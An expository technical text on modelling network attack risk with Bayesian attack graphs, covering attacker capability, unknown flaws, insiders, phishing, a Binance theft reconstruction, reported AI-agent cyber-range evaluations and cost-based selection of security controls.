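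The capability node is a shared cause, so the analyst can treat it like a shared step, solving the graph once for each skill level and averaging the results. The extra computation is small, since two levels only double it. The averaging has to come last, because averaging the exploit probabilities first gives 0.3 for every step, and the result is 0.027 again.

### The effect on a whole network

In the three-subnet network, the two kinds of error largely cancel. Suppose again that one attacker in five is highly capable, and split each of Singhal and Ou's figures for the software flaws so that its average stays the same:

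| Exploit | Highly capable attacker | Any other attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Browser | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| MySQL | 0.95 | 0.5125 | 0.6 |

The probability that the attacker compromises the database then rises from 0.47 to 0.48. The increase is small partly because luring an employee to a malicious page takes no special skill in this example.

The difference is larger once the administrator has patched the browsers. The only remaining route needs the Apache and MySQL exploits in sequence, and its probability is 0.17 instead of 0.12. Patching the browsers is still better than patching the web server, which would leave 0.44. But the 0.17 combines a 3% chance for most attackers with a 76% chance for the highly capable ones, so the patch protects much less against the attackers the company may fear most.

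### Sixty-two flaws in one browser

Homer and colleagues encountered hidden dependence when they applied their method to the servers and workstations of a university department. Most machines had at least a dozen attack paths, which pushed nearly every compromise probability towards 1. A server with 67 vulnerabilities had a probability of 0.99, and one with only four still had a probability of 0.89.

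The system administrator thought the number of vulnerable applications mattered more than the number of flaws. Of the 67 flaws, 62 were in Firefox, and an attacker who doesn't know how to exploit Firefox gains little from having 62 flaws to try. Ten flaws in ten applications would be more dangerous, because the attacker would probably know how to exploit at least one of them.

Homer and colleagues therefore added a "virtual" exploit node for each application. The node is true if the attacker can exploit that application. The exploit probability moves to this node, and the individual exploits that depend on it always work if the node is true. The two results changed to 0.98 and 0.73, a gap closer to the experienced administrators' judgement.

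The virtual node also corrects underestimates. If an attacker has to exploit the same flaw on two machines in turn, and the flaw has a 0.6 chance of being exploited, the original graph gives a 0.36 probability that both are compromised. Adding the virtual node raises this to 0.6, because an attacker who has succeeded on the first machine is almost certain to succeed on the second.

The administrator still didn't accept that the servers needed urgent patching. Most of the flaws were in programs such as browsers, which people rarely open on a server, but the model used an assumed 0.8 chance that somebody would. This guess probably matters more than the dependence. Two applications, each with an exploit probability of 0.6 and a 0.8 chance of being opened, would give the 0.73 result. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.02 would reduce that result to about 0.02.

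Virtual nodes are easy to add because a vulnerability scan lists the application each flaw belongs to, but they only connect flaws in the same application. With virtual nodes alone, exploiting Firefox does not raise the modeled probability that the attacker will succeed against MySQL. A capability node would connect the two. A model can include both kinds of node, with capability as a parent of the virtual nodes.

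### When one exploit makes the next one easier

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics*, describe a different kind of dependence, in which the first exploit puts the attacker in a better position for the second. In their example of two machines in a row, one has a flaw with a CVSS base score of 7.6 that an attacker can exploit from anywhere, and the other has a flaw with a score of 6.8 that an attacker can exploit only from the same local network.

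Dividing the scores by 10 and multiplying gives 0.76 × 0.68 = 0.52, whichever machine the attacker takes first. But taking the machine with the 7.6 flaw first gives the attacker the local access that the second exploit needs. The second flaw scores 6.8 rather than 7.6 only because it requires that access, so 6.8 is too low for an attacker who already has it.

The earlier Bayesian method of Frigault and colleagues lets the analyst raise the second probability, for example to 0.8, which gives a combined probability of 0.61. Cheng and colleagues object that the 0.8 is arbitrary. They instead change the flaw's access metric from "local network" to "anywhere" and recalculate its score as 7.6. The combined probability is then 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58.

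This makes the size of the adjustment less arbitrary, but only because the number comes from CVSS. The method mainly avoids counting a precondition twice, once in the graph and once in the CVSS score. It doesn't account for skill, since it would make the same adjustment for every attacker.

### Attacker profiles

Cheng and colleagues treat skill separately, giving each exploit a skill score based on its CVSS difficulty rating. They assume that an attacker can carry out every exploit up to their own skill level and none above it. A route therefore requires enough skill for its hardest step, and reaching a target requires only enough skill for the easiest route. In one of their examples, two routes to the target require skills of 1.59 and 3.49, so anyone with a skill of at least 1.59 can reach it.

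In the simulation, the lowest skill among the successful attackers almost exactly matched this score. This is a weak test of the score because the simulated attackers followed the same rule. The rule is still useful as an extreme case in which skill decides everything. In that case, an attack that requires three equally hard steps is no harder than one that requires a single step, and having three equally hard alternatives makes an attack no easier than having one.

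Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest another approach, in which each type of attacker, such as an opportunist or a well-funded group, has a separate set of exploit probabilities. An administrator can then select the type that seems to fit an attack in progress. They cite work by Baiardi and Sgandurra, who simulate the plans of intelligent attackers and record how often they succeed.

Averaging the profiles' results, weighted by how common each attacker type is, gives the same answer as a capability node, but the analyst must update the weights when evidence arrives. In the three-step example, an analyst who kept the weights at 0.2 and 0.8 after seeing the first exploit succeed would estimate the next exploit's chance of success at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Separate profiles seem more informative for planning, since the average can hide a gap as wide as the one between 3% and 76%.

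### Does this replace one guess with another?

One objection is that nobody can measure an attacker's capability. The ordinary graph requires one guess for each step, 0.3 in the example, while the new one requires three (0.2, 0.9 and 0.15) that are no better founded.

But leaving out the capability node is also a guess, because treating the steps as independent assumes that all attackers are equally good at each step. That is hard to believe of any group of people. The next table keeps the average success probability for each step at 0.3 and changes only the assumption about skill. In the last column, 30% of attackers succeed at every step and the rest fail at every step.

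| Event | Independent steps | Capability node | Skill decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps in a row succeed | 0.027 | 0.149 | 0.30 |
| Ten steps in a row succeed | 0.000006 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| At least one of three alternatives succeeds | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| The next step succeeds after one success | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The next step succeeds after one failure | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |

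For a chain of ten steps, the choice of assumption changes the result by a factor of about 50,000, more than any plausible error in a single exploit probability would. An analyst who can't justify a value for capability could calculate the results for all three columns and see whether the decision changes. It may also be easier to ask an experienced tester how likely an attacker who gets past the first machine is to get past the second.

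### AI agents on multi-step test networks

The dependence is hard to measure for human attackers, because the same person can't attack the same network ten times without remembering earlier attempts. Evaluators can measure it easily for AI agents by building a simulated network, called a cyber range, and running a model against it repeatedly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) covered a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, including the first completion of a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, *GPT-6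 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

| Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
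| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

In the Zero Energy results, the attacker's skill almost entirely determines whether an attack succeeds. A defender who didn't know which of the three models was attacking would put the attack's chance of success at about two in three. After seeing one run succeed or fail, the defender should expect the same model to repeat that result almost every time.

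However, an attacker is "highly capable" only relative to a particular network. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones. Capability also depends on resources, because the institute found that models got further when it let them process more text.

The ranges are easier than many real targets. On The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alert has no consequences. In the Zero Energy tests, the models' safeguards against misuse were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

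### What the number of completed steps reveals

If capability varies a lot between attackers, most attacks should either fail early or go all the way. In the three-step example, the attacker stops at the first failure, and the probabilities are:

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Capability node | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

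By contrast, one model has the same capability each time it runs. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Three of its ten runs reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, and 30% of runs still finished, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, or even fewer if capability varied between runs. More likely, some of the later steps were much harder than the rest, although with only seven failed runs the difference could be chance.

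A model can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to any single step. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this result can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan over a long attack. To tell which, evaluators would need to publish how many runs of each model reached each step and how many got past it, but the institute's charts show only the average number of steps and the range.

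Planning may need its own node. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, is based on the observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence. Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks would then overestimate the chance of completing a chain, whereas ignoring capability leads to an underestimate. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) similarly found that agents failed multi-step chains and that their results varied between runs.

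Both abilities seem to improve together from one model to the next. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every group of tasks except the hardest, which neither could do. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and from 27% to 59% on the complete scenarios. This supports using one capability variable as a parent of many exploits, but not one that raises every probability by the same factor. The difficulty labels are also a poor basis for setting exploit probabilities, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

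The share of capable attackers can also change. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that agents now do work that once required technical skill. If the share in the three-step example rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the average chance of success at each step would rise from 0.3 to 0.53, and the chance of completing all three from 0.149 to 0.37. RAND also observed one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Separate attackers may therefore not be independent either, particularly if the defender hasn't fully cleaned up after the first.

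## How are unknown flaws, insiders and deceived staff included?

Most attack graphs start from the output of a vulnerability scanner, which can only list flaws already reported. The tool that Poolsappasit and colleagues built, for example, reads a scanner's table of flaws and a map of the network, then adds the consequences of each flaw until there are no new ones to add. A route through a flaw missing from the table is not in the graph, so the model gives it a probability of zero. The graph also omits, and the model gives zero probability to, any route through an employee who steals files they are allowed to open or who runs a malicious program believing it to be genuine.

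The omission matters most in well-defended networks. Once the administrator of the three-subnet network patches Apache, MySQL and the browsers, the graph gives the database a compromise probability of 0, which can't be right.

### An extra route into each machine

One remedy is to give each privilege node an extra parent, an exploit node for an unknown flaw in the relevant program. This exploit node has the same preconditions as any other attack on that program, such as network access to a server. The next table assumes that the attacker has an independent 0.05 chance of being able to use an unknown flaw in each of the three programs.

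| State of the network | Database compromised, known flaws only | With unknown flaws added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Web server patched | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Browsers patched | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| All three programs patched | 0 | 0.004 |

In the bottom row, the attacker needs one unknown flaw to take the web server or the workstation, and another to take the database. The web server stays uncompromised with probability 0.95. For the workstation, the probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.96, because an employee also has to open a malicious page. The attacker therefore gains network access to the database with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.088, and takes the database with probability 0.088 × 0.05 = 0.0044.

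Without preconditions, a flat 5% chance of compromise for the database wherever the attacker is would give 0.05 in the bottom row. That is 11 times as high as with them, because it ignores the firewall. Two machines that run the same program should also share one node for its unknown flaw, like the virtual nodes that Homer and colleagues use for applications. Otherwise the model gives the attacker two separate chances to discover the same flaw.

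The 0.05 is still a guess, and it is harder to guess than the exploit probability of a known flaw because an unknown flaw has no CVSS rating.

### Replacing the zeros in the tables

Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest a quicker change, replacing the zeros in the probability tables with small positive numbers. In their test network, an attacker normally needs root access on the mail server before running a particular port scan from it, so proof of the scan would make root access certain. If the administrator allows for a zero-day that makes the scan possible without root access, proof of the scan raises the probability of root access, but not to 1.

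For an OR node, this is the same as adding a leak. In the four-node example, suppose the chance of root access to the FTP server is 0.02 instead of 0 when both B and C are false. With the original prior of 0.7 for a remote attacker, proof of root access now raises the probability of a remote attacker to 0.99 instead of 1. With a prior of 0.01, the same proof raises it to only 0.30, because an unknown cause is then more likely in the model than a remote attacker.

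The 0.30 is reasonable if the 0.02 represents an insider, because root access can then occur without a remote attacker. It is wrong if the 0.02 represents an unknown flaw that the remote attacker uses, because that requires the attacker to be present. Adding an exploit node for the flaw, with an arrow from the remote attacker, would keep the probability at 1. The extra node therefore seems better whenever the analyst can state the preconditions, and small numbers in place of zeros are best kept for causes that nobody can describe.

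### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, avoid guessing these probabilities by counting flaws instead. They start from the worst-case assumption that nobody can measure which unknown flaws are more likely to exist. Any service that is accessible over the network might have one, and so might any firewall. Their metric, *k*, is the smallest number of different unknown flaws with which an attacker could reach the target:

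*k* = minimum, over all routes to the target, of the number of distinct unknown flaws on the route

A flaw that the attacker uses on several machines counts once. If a service runs without isolation, a step from its own account to full control of the machine adds nothing to the count.

In their introductory example, an attacker on the internet wants root access to host 2. A firewall blocks incoming traffic to host 2 but lets it through to host 1. Host 1 runs a web server and SSH, a program for remote logins, and host 2 also runs SSH. None of these programs has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph contains no route to host 2. The administrator has to decide whether host 1 should accept SSH connections from anyone, or filter them and accept only approved addresses. The table shows how many unknown flaws each route requires:

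| Route to host 2 | SSH open to everyone | SSH filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on host 1, then SSH on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SSH on host 1, then SSH on host 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then SSH on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *k*, the lowest of the three | 1 | 2 |

If SSH is open to everyone, an attacker needs only one flaw to take the second route, because the same flaw works on both hosts. If host 1 filters its connections, the attacker also needs a flaw in the filter. The two settings look equally safe in the ordinary graph, but the filtered one is safer when measured by the number of flaws an attacker needs.

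A higher *k* should mean a safer network because all the flaws have to be available at the same time, apply to the same network and be usable by the same attacker. Each one also stops being a zero-day once somebody discloses it. Wang and colleagues point out that the probability would fall exponentially with *k* if the flaws were independent, but their metric doesn't rely on that assumption.

The count *k* can rank networks but doesn't measure how much safer one is than another. Suppose each of the four programs in the example has a 5% chance of a usable unknown flaw, independently of the others. With SSH open to everyone, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.05. With the filter, the attacker needs the SSH flaw and at least one of the three others, so the probability falls to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>), or about 0.007. The filter therefore makes success about seven times less likely.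 If only one other program could provide the second flaw, success would be twenty times less likely (0.05<sup>2</sup>), but *k* would be the same because it doesn't depend on the number of routes.

The ranking itself can also be wrong. An attack that needs one unknown flaw in a very carefully written program, with a probability of 0.1%, gives *k* = 1. An attack that needs two unknown flaws in careless programs, with a probability of 10% each, gives *k* = 2, although it is ten times as likely to be possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all unknown flaws as equally likely, and suggest weighting them as an extension.

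A given *k* also offers less protection against attackers who have more zero-days. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four. Raising *k* from 1 to 2 may not hinder a group with that many available.

The metric is most useful for catching changes that look safe but aren't. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, an administrator wants to add a backup for an important server, and an attacker has to compromise both copies. Without the backup, *k* is 2. Placing the backup near the original leaves *k* at 2, because the same flaw in the file-sharing service can be used to compromise both. Placing it behind a web server with a known flaw, and opening the firewall between the two copies, lowers *k* to 1. Placing it in a third location raises *k* to 3. In another case study, running different software on three parallel web servers doesn't raise *k*, because the attacker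 needs to compromise only one of them.

Computing *k* exactly is NP-hard, but checking whether it reaches a small fixed threshold takes polynomial time. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a follow-up by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, objects that the original method also assumes someone has already generated the complete attack graph. An analyst with such a graph could report *k* next to the compromise probability. A target with a low probability but *k* = 1 deserves closer review, because its safety depends on a guess about a single program.

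### Reconstructing an attack that used an unknown flaw

The methods so far estimate what an attacker could do. *Using Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Identification of Zero-Day Attack Paths* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2018) describes ZePro, a system for finding out what an attacker has already done. Sun, Dai and colleagues assume that an attacker can rarely use zero-days for every step, so some steps will set off alerts. To fill in the steps between the alerts, ZePro uses records of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they read a file or open a connection. An attacker can hardly avoid making these calls, even when exploiting a flaw that nobody knows about.

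ZePro works in four stages:

1. Record the system calls on every machine. If a process reads a file, draw an arrow from the file to the process. If it writes to one, draw the arrow the other way.
2. Create a new node for a process, file or connection each time something else affects it. As in a graph with time slices, this prevents cycles.
3. Enter the alerts as evidence, and compute the probability that each node is infected.
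4. Keep the nodes with a probability of at least 0.8, along with any that lie between two of them.

An infected object stays infected. A healthy one becomes infected with probability 0.9 if it receives data from an infected source, and with probability 0.0001 otherwise.

Sun and colleagues tested ZePro on an attack with three steps. The attacker guessed a key to an SSH server, uploaded a malicious file to a badly configured file server, and gained control of a workstation that ran the file. The last step used a Linux kernel flaw made public in 2009, which the researchers treated as unknown by pretending it was still 2008. In 40 minutes, three machines made 143,120 system calls, which ZePro reduced to a Bayesian network of 1,853 nodes.

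The reconstructed path contained 77 objects, compared with 175 for an earlier system that did not use probabilities. It passed through the file server, even though no sensor had raised an alert there, and included the memory area that the kernel exploit had used. An investigator would still have to read the 77 objects to find the flaw, but that is manageable.

The probabilities are better for ranking objects than for estimating how likely an infection is. The 0.9 is a setting, and Sun and colleagues found that lowering it to 0.5 changed the results considerably. In that case, they recommend lowering the 0.8 threshold too. The results also depend on having several alerts. When ZePro had only one other alert, an object's infection probability was 98% if a file-integrity alert was true and 30% if it was false. With all the other alerts included, the difference was less than one percentage point.

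An attack that sets off no alerts would escape detection. Sun and colleagues consider this very unlikely, but their argument is about attackers who need exploits, and someone who already has permission to read the files may not need any.

### Insiders

Unlike the attackers in the earlier examples, an insider starts inside the network and often already has the access needed to do damage. The analyst can represent insiders by adding starting nodes for people in different positions. In the three-subnet network, an employee at a workstation can already send traffic to the database, so that employee needs only the MySQL exploit. A database administrator needs no exploit, so the arrow from the administrator's account to the data has a probability of 1.

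| Who tries to get the data | Nothing patched | Browsers patched | MySQL patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Employee at a workstation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Database administrator | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the browsers greatly reduces the risk from an outsider but does not change the risk from either insider. Patching MySQL stops both the outsider and the employee at a workstation, but no patch stops the administrator.

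These figures assume that the person tries. For outsiders, Muñoz-González and colleagues set the starting node's probability to 1. Doing the same for insiders would treat every employee as a thief and make the database's compromise certain. Wang and colleagues have a similar problem because their count cannot represent the probability that an insider attacks. They include an insider by giving the attacker a privilege at the start, and they warn that doing so on every machine gives the trivial result that no network is safe. They suggest a probabilistic model as future work.

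A Bayesian attack graph can include motive as a variable. Each insider, or each role, gets a node that is true if the person tries to steal the data during the chosen period. If the administrator has a 0.5% chance of trying within a year, the probability of a theft by that route is 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. For an employee at a workstation who is equally likely to try, it is 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003. The node lets the analyst revise the estimate of motive, for example after a round of dismissals, without changing the rest of the graph.

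Trusting everybody who has a local account, as the administrators in the MulVAL test did, is riskier than it seems. Even if trust in each person is well founded, small probabilities of motive add up over a large staff. Suppose 700 people had such accounts, and each had a 0.1% chance of turning against the organisation within a year. The chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.999<sup>700</sup>, or about 50%.

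Intrusion alerts give little information about insiders. A sensor that looks for exploits has nothing to detect when an administrator copies a table with an ordinary command, so the absence of an alert shouldn't lower the probability of insider theft. A sensor for unusual behaviour can help, but most of its alerts are false because the prior probability of theft is low. Suppose it detects half of all thefts by administrators and wrongly flags 1% of honest administrators. An alert then raises the probability of theft from 0.5% to 20%, so 80% of alerts are false.

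The node for legitimate access should have a second parent, because an outsider who takes over the administrator's account can do everything the administrator can. Deceiving somebody may be the easiest way to take over the account.

### Deceived staff

Singhal and Ou give the step that lures an employee to a malicious page a probability of 0.8, without specifying how many employees there are or how long the attacker keeps trying. An analyst can calculate this figure from a rate per person. If each of *n* people falls for a message with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

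Pr(at least one person is deceived) = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>

With a rate of 2% and 100 people, this gives 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 0.87. Singhal and Ou's 0.8 corresponds to about 80 people at the same rate. The 2% is only an illustration, and a company that sends its staff simulated phishing messages can substitute its own figure. The number of people often matters as much as the rate:

| Rate per person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
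|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A company with 1,000 employees should therefore assume that somebody will fall for a message, however good its training is. But if the attacker needs one of five engineers with access to a particular system, a 2% rate gives only a 10% chance of success when each gets one message. If the attacker sends each of them a new message every month for a year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup> = 70%. The node's probability therefore needs a stated period, which should match the period used for the exploits in the same graph.

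When people receive the same message, their chances of being fooled are linked, because some messages are more convincing than others. Suppose that one message in ten fools 11% of its readers and the rest fool 1%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a single message fools at least one of 100 people falls from 87% to 67%. A spam filter that blocks a message for everyone has a similar effect. The simple formula becomes more accurate over many different messages, because the convincing and unconvincing ones average out.

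The rate also has to match the step in the graph, so opening a page, typing in a password and running a program each need their own rate. If the attack also requires a browser exploit that works with probability 0.9, and all the employees use the same browser, the analyst should apply the 0.9 once, after combining the employees' probabilities, which gives 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78. Applying it to each person separately gives 0.84, because the model then treats the exploit's success as independent for each of the 100 people.

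A general phishing rate would be a poor guide to the chance of success for an attacker who spends weeks on one engineer. In that case *n* is small and *r* may be far above 2%. A test with mass emails doesn't measure *r* for this kind of attack.

### The Binance theft as an attack graph

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's preliminary account, the *Security Incident Update* published the next day, said that the incident "may involve" the compromised laptop of a DevOps engineer, who maintains the systems that a company's software runs on. The laptop gave the attacker access to a service container (a packaged program running on a server), which let them submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had leaked a wallet's private key, the secret that controls the wallet's funds.

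On 3 November, Binance (2026) published its initial findings. The company said that the attack affected about $6.34 billion in assets, of which about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, and that it had closed the entry points and rebuilt or replaced the systems on the attack path. In a news report on the findings, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool as earlier steps in the attack. Tom's Hardware, in *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, identifies the tampered tool as a malicious download of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

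According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the breach began in June and grew through September and October, exposing the systems of developers who work on Binance's wallets.

These accounts suggest a chain of six nodes, in which each step makes the next one possible:

| Node | Basis | Would a vulnerability scan have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
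| 1. An engineer takes part in a sham job interview | News reports | No, this is deception |
| 2. The tampered tool runs on an engineer's computer | News reports | No, the tool is malicious rather than flawed |
| 3. The attacker controls the computer | Binance's preliminary statement and news reports | No, if running the tool was enough |
| 4. The attacker uses the internal AI tool | News reports | No, if the tool worked as designed |
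| 5. The attacker has access to a service container | Binance's preliminary statement | Only if this step used a known flaw |
| 6. The attacker submits withdrawals | Binance's preliminary statement | No, if the container had permission to submit them |

Placing the AI tool between the computer and the container is an inference. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, reports that the compromised computer and the AI tool both helped make the theft possible, which fits this order but doesn't prove it. The attacker may instead have used the tool and the container on separate routes.

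The attack may also have used software flaws. EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026) reported on 31 October that the investigation also covered vulnerabilities in Binance's systems, though nobody had confirmed that they played a part. Binance's findings are provisional. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that an independent review will follow, and that Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them.

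A scan would have missed the first two nodes, so a graph built only from its output would have had no route for the attacker to start on. The methods above could have added one. In an invented example, if attackers approach 20 engineers over five months, and each has a 5% chance of running a tampered tool in that time, the second node has a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%. A patient attacker can therefore have a good chance of success even when each target is unlikely to be deceived.

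An AI tool needs its own node, with an arrow from every account that can give it instructions and an arrow to every system it can act on. Even without a flaw that a scanner could list, a tool with broad permissions can connect parts of a network that the firewalls were meant to keep apart.

This graph is much easier to draw in November than it would have been in May, because the chain contains only the route that worked. A defender working in advance would have had to think of sham interviews along with many other tricks that nobody used. One theft also isn't enough to estimate the probabilities, since it doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

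## Which security controls reduce expected loss most?

Few companies can afford to fix every weakness in an attack graph, so they have to choose among patches, firewall rules, monitoring and other controls. An analyst can use a Bayesian attack graph to calculate how much each combination of controls would lower the probabilities of compromise. If the analyst also estimates the loss from each compromise and the cost of each control, they can find the combination that reduces expected loss most for the money.

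### Controls as nodes

Poolsappasit and colleagues represent a control as an extra node, which is true if the administrator puts the control in place. The administrator decides this, so the node's probability is always 0 or 1. Arrows lead from the control to the nodes whose probability tables it changes directly, and it lowers at least one entry in each table. The usual calculation then gives the effects further along the graph. For example, disconnecting the network from the internet sets the prior probability of the remote attacker to 0, so every later node also has probability 0.

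One of their examples adds a "local access control" to the four-node graph, at the node for root access to the FTP server:

| What the attacker has achieved | Chance of root access without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C only | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With these entries, the control lowers the overall probability of root access from 0.606 to 0.379. But Poolsappasit and colleagues chose the new entries by judgement, and they are inconsistent: an attacker who has achieved both B and C is less likely to gain root access than one who has achieved only one of them. If the control only affects the exploit from C, lowering its probability to 0.75, noisy-OR gives 0.91 in the top row, and the overall probability falls only to 0.55. It is safer to change the exploit probabilities and use noisy-OR to recalculate the table.

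### Putting a value on a plan

For each node *j*, the analyst estimates a gain *G*<sub>j</sub> if the attacker doesn't compromise it and a loss *L*<sub>j</sub> if the attacker does. The node's expected value is

*V*<sub>j</sub> = (1 − Pr(*S*<sub>j</sub>)) × *G*<sub>j</sub> − Pr(*S*<sub>j</sub>) × *L*<sub>j</sub>

where Pr(*S*<sub>j</sub>) is its compromise probability under the chosen controls. The outcome of a plan is the sum of these values over all the nodes, with the starting nodes counted as zero. The cost of the plan is the sum of its controls' costs.

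The formula can also be written as *G*<sub>j</sub> − Pr(*S*<sub>j</sub>) × (*G*<sub>j</sub> + *L*<sub>j</sub>). The first term is the same for every plan, so a control's benefit at a node is the reduction in probability times (*G*<sub>j</sub> + *L*<sub>j</sub>). An analyst who enters the same lost revenue as both a gain and a loss therefore counts it twice. Only differences between plans matter, and a positive total doesn't mean the network is safe.

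Poolsappasit and colleagues pose two optimization problems. The single-objective problem is to maximize *α* × outcome − *β* × cost, where the weights *α* and *β* add up to 1. The two-objective problem uses no weights. The goal is to find every plan whose outcome or cost can't be improved without making the other worse. The administrator can compare these plans to see how much the outcome can improve with more spending.

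They solved the first problem with 21 different weightings, and neighbouring weights often led to the same plan. The two-objective search found those plans and several more, costing between 200 and 700 units. One likely reason is that a weighted sum can never select a plan in a dent in the trade-off curve, even if no other plan beats it on both objectives. Weights are also an awkward way to express a budget, which is easier to state as a spending limit. If outcomes and costs are both in money, equal weights maximize what is left after paying for the controls.

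### Thirteen controls, 8,192 plans

The test network has eight hosts in two subnets and about 20 attack scenarios. Each plan either uses or omits each of 13 controls, so there are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 plans. Poolsappasit and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random plans. In each of 50 generations, it keeps the better plans, combines pairs of them, and occasionally adds or removes a single control.

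One run of the genetic algorithm creates at most 2,600 plans, but each search was run five times to check that the results were stable, for a total of up to 13,000. Evaluating all 8,192 possible plans would have taken less work and guaranteed finding the best one. The genetic algorithm becomes useful with more controls, since 40 controls allow more than a trillion plans.

With no controls, the expected outcome is a gain of 622 units. After two detected incidents on the mail server, the posterior probabilities change this to an expected loss of 398. The monetary values are invented, so these figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about real networks. The next table shows the seven controls with the highest net benefit when each is used alone. The last column divides the improvement over 622 by the control's cost.

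| Control | Cost | Outcome | Net benefit | Improvement per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH patch | 63 | 1,408 | 723 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft workaround | 14 | 1,202 | 566 | 41.5 |
| Filter external traffic | 70 | 1,209 | 517 | 8.4 |
| Limit DNS access | 53 | 1,001 | 326 | 7.1 |
| Disable port scans | 11 | 875 | 242 | 23.0 |
| Disable WebDAV | 250 | 1,096 | 224 | 1.9 |
| MS09-004 workaround | 31 | 861 | 208 | 7.7 |

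An administrator with a budget of 200 units who works down this list buys the first four controls, which cost 200 and yield 2,674. Replacing the fourth with the fifth and seventh lowers the total cost to 189 and raises the yield to 2,809. Poolsappasit and colleagues conclude that administrators shouldn't choose controls by their individual outcomes.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the ranking fails mainly by ignoring each control's cost. Ranking by improvement per unit of cost selects the better plan: the Microsoft workaround, the port-scan change, the OpenSSH patch, the traffic filter and the MS09-004 workaround.

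### Why the benefits don't add up

Two pairs of controls in the same experiment are stronger evidence against ranking controls by their individual benefits. Disabling port scans improves the outcome by 253 and filtering external traffic improves it by 587, but together they improve it by only 729, less than the sum of 840. Adding a firewall improves it by 259 and the Microsoft workaround improves it by 580, but together they improve it by 1,114, more than the sum of 839.

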